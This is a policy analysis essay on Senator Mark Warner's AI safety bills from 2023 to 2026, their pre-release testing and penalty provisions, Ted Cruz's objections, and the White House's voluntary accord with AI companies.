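Warner liked Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum better than the section of the executive order that had called for it. A year earlier he had held the order's overlap with his bills against it, but in *Senate Intelligence Chairman Mark R. Warner on President Biden's National Security Memorandum* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2024) he was "gratified" that the memorandum appeared to implement many of his legislative proposals, including requirements to promote research on AI security and deal with cyber vulnerabilities in AI systems. The claim is plausible, since his committee had voted 17 to 0 that May for an intelligence bill that would create an AI Security Center, according to *Bipartisan Intelligence Reform Bill led by Rubio Clears Key Procedural Hurdle* (Guillamont, 2024).

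Warner still wanted "a clearer strategy to engage the private sector" on threats to AI systems and their supply chain. He had made largely the same request to Biden fifteen months earlier.

### The revocation

When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the instruction to collect reports from AI developers lapsed, as did any unfinished agency work that had no other legal basis. Revocation does not automatically cancel rules and guidance that agencies have already issued, so Trump told officials, in a further order published on 31 January (Federal Register, 2025), to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order.

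Duties that Congress had written into law did not depend on the order. Sections 6702 and 7513 still required the Director of National Intelligence to have policies on AI. Federal agencies also had to publish yearly inventories of how they used AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) attributes that requirement to both the Advancing American AI Act and the order.

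Biden also relied on a statute, the Defense Production Act, to demand the company reports. The act did not require him or his successor to demand them, so a new president could stop. Warner's case for legislation is strongest for these reports, provided that the new law itself requires companies to submit them. Even then, an administration that disliked the law could ignore the reports or decline to punish companies that sent none.

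In his 2023 statement, Warner objected that the order was shallow in places and repeated work that Congress had begun. Both criticisms would have applied equally to an order that lasted for decades, and he did not mention the risk of revocation. Congress had no reporting law ready to pass in October 2023, so if Biden had waited for one, the largest developers would not have had even the temporary reporting duty that the order created.

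## What Warner meant by legislation, and what became of it

In 2023 Warner called for legislation but did not describe what it would do. His statements and letters about the July commitments and the executive order named no regulator, penalty or licensing requirement. They left unclear whether he wanted an agency that could keep a dangerous model off the market or only a rule that companies must report their test results. Most objections to regulating AI apply far more to such an agency than to a reporting rule.

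### The bills of 2023 and 2024

Warner's early bills mostly set requirements for the government. In November 2023 he and Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, proposed requiring federal agencies to follow the government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Companies would have been bound only if they wanted to sell AI to those agencies. Warner's Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act would have required financial regulators to coordinate their response to deepfakes and other AI tools that could disrupt markets, according to Barnabi, in *Sen. Warner leads introduction of legislation*.

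In 2024 Warner and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act. According to The Verge's *AI security bill aims to prevent safety breaches of AI models*, it would have created a database of security breaches in AI systems and an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. The bill again gave the main duties to officials. Congress set up the center through that year's Intelligence Authorization Act, and Warner later made it central to his plan for testing new models.

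By 2026 Republicans controlled the Senate and Warner was vice chairman of the Intelligence Committee. When the Trump White House published its own outline for AI legislation that March, he responded much as he had to Biden. In his office's *Warner Statement on the White House's AI Legislative Framework* (2026), he said the outline takes "some steps in the right direction but lacks significant substance". He then named subjects that needed laws, including children's privacy and fake intimate images, but this was still closer to a list of topics than to a plan for regulation.

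That spring, after an AI company held back a new model as too dangerous for the public, Warner said he was not sure every company would have been as responsible about the timing. "Who can we rely on before this gets released into the wild?" he asked, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. This is a better argument for a statute than his 2023 complaint about companies rushing out products, because even if the leading company behaves well, the public still depends on the least careful company that can build such a model.

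### The Secure A.I. Development Act

On 21 July 2026, three years to the day after the July commitments, Warner announced six AI bills covering data centres, worker retraining, doctoral programmes, AI agents, sexual images and the security of frontier models. In his speech, which his office released as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), he repeated his old argument that Congress had waited too long to act on social media. He also said the most advanced models needed a higher standard of security before release than an ordinary software update.

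The bill on frontier models is the first detailed answer to the question of what he wanted the government to do. According to the text, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), it would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days, the Commerce Department sets up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards body. Five agencies choose members, and the department adds outside experts, including some from AI companies. The board develops tests for deciding which capabilities are dangerous.
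2. Every provider of a frontier model registers it with NIST before putting it on the market. A provider can contest the need to register.
3. At least 21 days before release, the provider gives the NSA's AI Security Center access to the model, including its weights and the software needed to run it.
4. The NSA runs a secure test site where researchers and operators of critical infrastructure can try the model before the public gets it. It then sends the provider guidance on security threats.
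5. If a provider releases a model without giving access, NIST tells the Attorney General, who must allow the provider seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. A provider that does not comply faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available without the NSA's guidance.

The bill defines a frontier model as one that performs, or "could be modified" to perform, at a high level on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health and safety. The July commitments had defined their scope by comparison with the strongest models on the market, and Biden's order by the amount of computing used in training. Because Warner's definition depends on what a model can do, it would cover a fairly cheap model that was unusually good at hacking, which partly addresses his 2023 complaint about less capable models. It also creates uncertainty for developers,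 who can count the operations used in training but may not know what somebody else could turn their model into.

*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, calls this "a mandatory secure testing environment". Access to the model is mandatory, but the bill calls the NSA's guidance "voluntary", and nothing in the testing provisions lets the agency delay or stop a release because of what it finds. A company could hand over its model, learn that it helps with attacks on power stations, wait out the 21 days and release it. The July commitments and the order had the same gap. The new bill would still let officials learn of the danger before the release and warn the power companies, but it falls well short of a licence.

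The bill's penalty clause mentions only breaches of the access rules, whereas PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* applies the daily fine to breaches of the registration rules as well. At the minimum rate of $100,000 a day, a year of noncompliance would cost $36.5 million. That is not much for companies that are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and equipment, but the bill sets no maximum fine.

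The bill's definition makes no exception for open-source models, but a company that released one without giving access could not fully fix this within seven days. It could take the model off its own website, but other people's copies would stay in circulation. The duty to give access for testing before release therefore matters most for these models.

Other parts of the bill address complaints Warner made in 2023. Its definition of a security vulnerability includes data poisoning, one of the first risks in his April letter. NIST would have a year to set up a confidential channel through which companies, researchers and others could report attacks and accidents. Reporting would be voluntary, and Warner compared the scheme to the one airlines use to learn from near misses. One clause would require the NSA to use computing resources provided under Biden's order, which Trump had revoked eighteen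 months earlier. The clause is probably left over from an older draft.

The SAFE AI Act, part of the package, followed up on Warner's 2023 list of abuses. It would have NIST lead testing of whether models can generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, and it would bar federal agencies from buying models that can. It would also ban software designed to bypass safety controls. Victims could sue over abuse material made with their likeness, a remedy that watermarks do not provide.

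The Trump administration already had a voluntary version of pre-release access. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, told agencies to create a framework under which developers could submit models up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". Officials had reportedly considered compulsory reviews but dropped the idea, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, by the law firm King & Spalding, compares the two schemes. Warner's minimum of 21 days is shorter than the voluntary maximum, so the main change in his bill is that access becomes mandatory.

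The bill made little progress. PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th) Legislative Design* records that the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs. The bill had no cosponsors, whereas Warner had Republican partners in 2023 and 2024.

The timing also served Warner politically. He was running for re-election in Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, and Curi (2026) wrote in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* that he had made AI "a defining issue of his midterm race". He had rejected proposals from the left to halt data-centre construction. The campaign may explain why he presented six bills at once with an accompanying booklet, but not the underlying demand, which he had been making since April 2023.

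### The September bill

On September 24, Warner told Virginia reporters that he had "a basket full of legislation" and that the issue had now "arrived", according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*. That day he and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the vote but fails if a single senator objects. He told the Senate that the bill was "as pared down as possible". It is pared down in scope, since he had left out workers, AI agents and much else, but it requires more of developers than the July bill, judging by the terms in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

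| | July bill | September bill |
|---|---|---|
| Board | In NIST, a part of the Commerce Department; develops tests and recommends good practice | In the Commerce Department; sets enforceable technical standards and security controls |
| Access before release | 21 days, for the NSA | 45 days, for the board |
| Safety plans | Recommendations from the board | Developers must have them |
| Reports of incidents | Voluntary | Compulsory within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |

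The largest change is that the September board could have set enforceable standards for how companies protect their systems, while the July board would only have advised them. The September bill was the first of Warner's AI bills that would have made a government body something like a safety regulator for frontier models.

Schatz gave the simplest argument for it. He said the companies were approaching some of the largest initial public offerings in history, and he doubted they would put safety ahead of the share price. His argument would apply even if every chief executive were honest. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, added that AI firms had themselves disclosed safety incidents in recent weeks.

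Cruz objected, and the request failed. One objection was enough to block it, so the failure doesn't show how many senators would have voted for the bill. Warner had expected to lose, telling the reporters on the 24th, "Probably won't happen, but I'm going to keep pushing."

### Cruz's reasons

Cruz said that he shared the concerns about safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. But he opposed Warner's bill for four reasons.

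He thought it gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". This is a reasonable worry about a body that could write binding rules for a whole industry, and Warner himself had recently given some evidence for it. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Warner's office, describes an August letter in which he and four other Democrats complained about the administration's "unpredictable oversight" of frontier models and its opaque standards for judging them. The September bill would have given the same administration's Commerce Department more power. Warner could reply that written standards are less arbitrary than improvised ones, and a right of appeal to a court might satisfy both men.

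Cruz also said that federal standards must "address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". He and the White House wanted a federal law to override state rules on AI, and this was probably a harder obstacle than the board's powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft from Senate negotiators earlier that month that would have overridden state AI laws, imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The draft went further than Warner's July bill on blocking releases. Senators who wanted a strict federal law could therefore trade with those who wanted to stop the states from regulating. Whether that trade is worth making depends on how strong the federal law is, since a weak one could leave people with less protection than some states already give them.

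His third reason was that Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". Warner was asking the Senate to pass the September bill without a committee hearing or amendments when it was five days old and did not yet have a number, which is quick for a law that would create a new regulator. But Warner's July bill had by then been in Cruz's committee for ten weeks, and the talks Cruz preferred had stalled. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," he said in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), published that morning. Any committee action would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the November elections and the new Congress in January.

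Finally, Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Two weeks earlier, Warner had told PBS News that the United States could make AI safer without losing that race. A 45-day wait puts an American developer at a disadvantage if a Chinese company can release a rival product in the meantime, but it delays only the release of a finished model, and the developer can keep training the next one. Warner also argued that testing would help protect American models from theft, in which case some safety rules would strengthen the American position. Neither senator estimated how much time the country could lose without falling behind.

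Republicans also disagreed among themselves. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory testing before release in a newspaper article published the day Cruz objected. Tillis, Warner's partner in 2024, instead wanted to find out which self-imposed rules the industry thought it could work under, perhaps with some form of certification.

### The White House accord

Trump had lunch with the heads of the largest AI companies while the Senate was declining to consider Warner's bill. Later that day the White House released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", signed by Trump and by leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding"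 voluntary controls* (2026) describes the commitment as a set of voluntary safety standards, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

Three years after the July commitments, the White House had again chosen a company pledge. The two differ in several ways.

| | July commitments, 2023 | White House accord, 2026 |
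|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, including Amazon and Microsoft | Six companies, four of which had signed in July 2023 |
| Scope | Eight promises about models and research, five of them only for models stronger than any on the market | How each company supervises itself |
| Auditing | Outside experts help to test models, but nobody audits the company | An external auditor assesses whether the company's internal controls work |
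| Penalties | None of their own | None of its own; Trump called it "morally binding" |
| Later law | A first step towards binding obligations | It "may make sense" over time to turn the steps into law |

The auditor is an improvement, since critics in 2023 had complained that nobody would check whether the companies kept their promises. Under the accord, a committee of each company's board must also evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Bad findings would then reach directors who can overrule the managers. But those directors answer to shareholders who profit from a quick release, which was Schatz's point.

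The accord is vaguer than the July 2023 commitments about what companies must do. The commitments listed the dangers that companies should test for, such as help with biological weapons, while the accord calls for "robust internal controls" and makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". An auditor can only check a company against a standard, and if the company writes that standard itself, a clean report may mean little. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", but gave it no power over a company that fell short. He said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the accord, as Rugaber and colleagues reported.

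Warner had made his case on the Senate floor before the White House published the accord, so he was not replying to its text. His bill still differed from the accord on the main points. It would have given a public board control of the standards, given the government access to each new model before release, and bound companies that declined to sign the accord. On 1 October he said he would keep pushing the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). By then the Senate had left Washington, and he expected Congress to stay away until after the elections on 3 November.

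### After the elections

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that AI bills were still in committee in December and that members were already discussing what the next Congress would do. The public seemed to agree with Warner on the general need for AI safeguards. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Those results do not settle who should set the standards or whether states should keep their own laws, the questions on which Warner and Cruz had disagreed. Schatz had wanted the Senate to take up AI in the lame-duck session, and Cruz had left open the possibility of committee action then. If Warner's two bills on frontier models do not pass before the new Congress convenes in January, they will lapse and a sponsor will have to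 reintroduce them.
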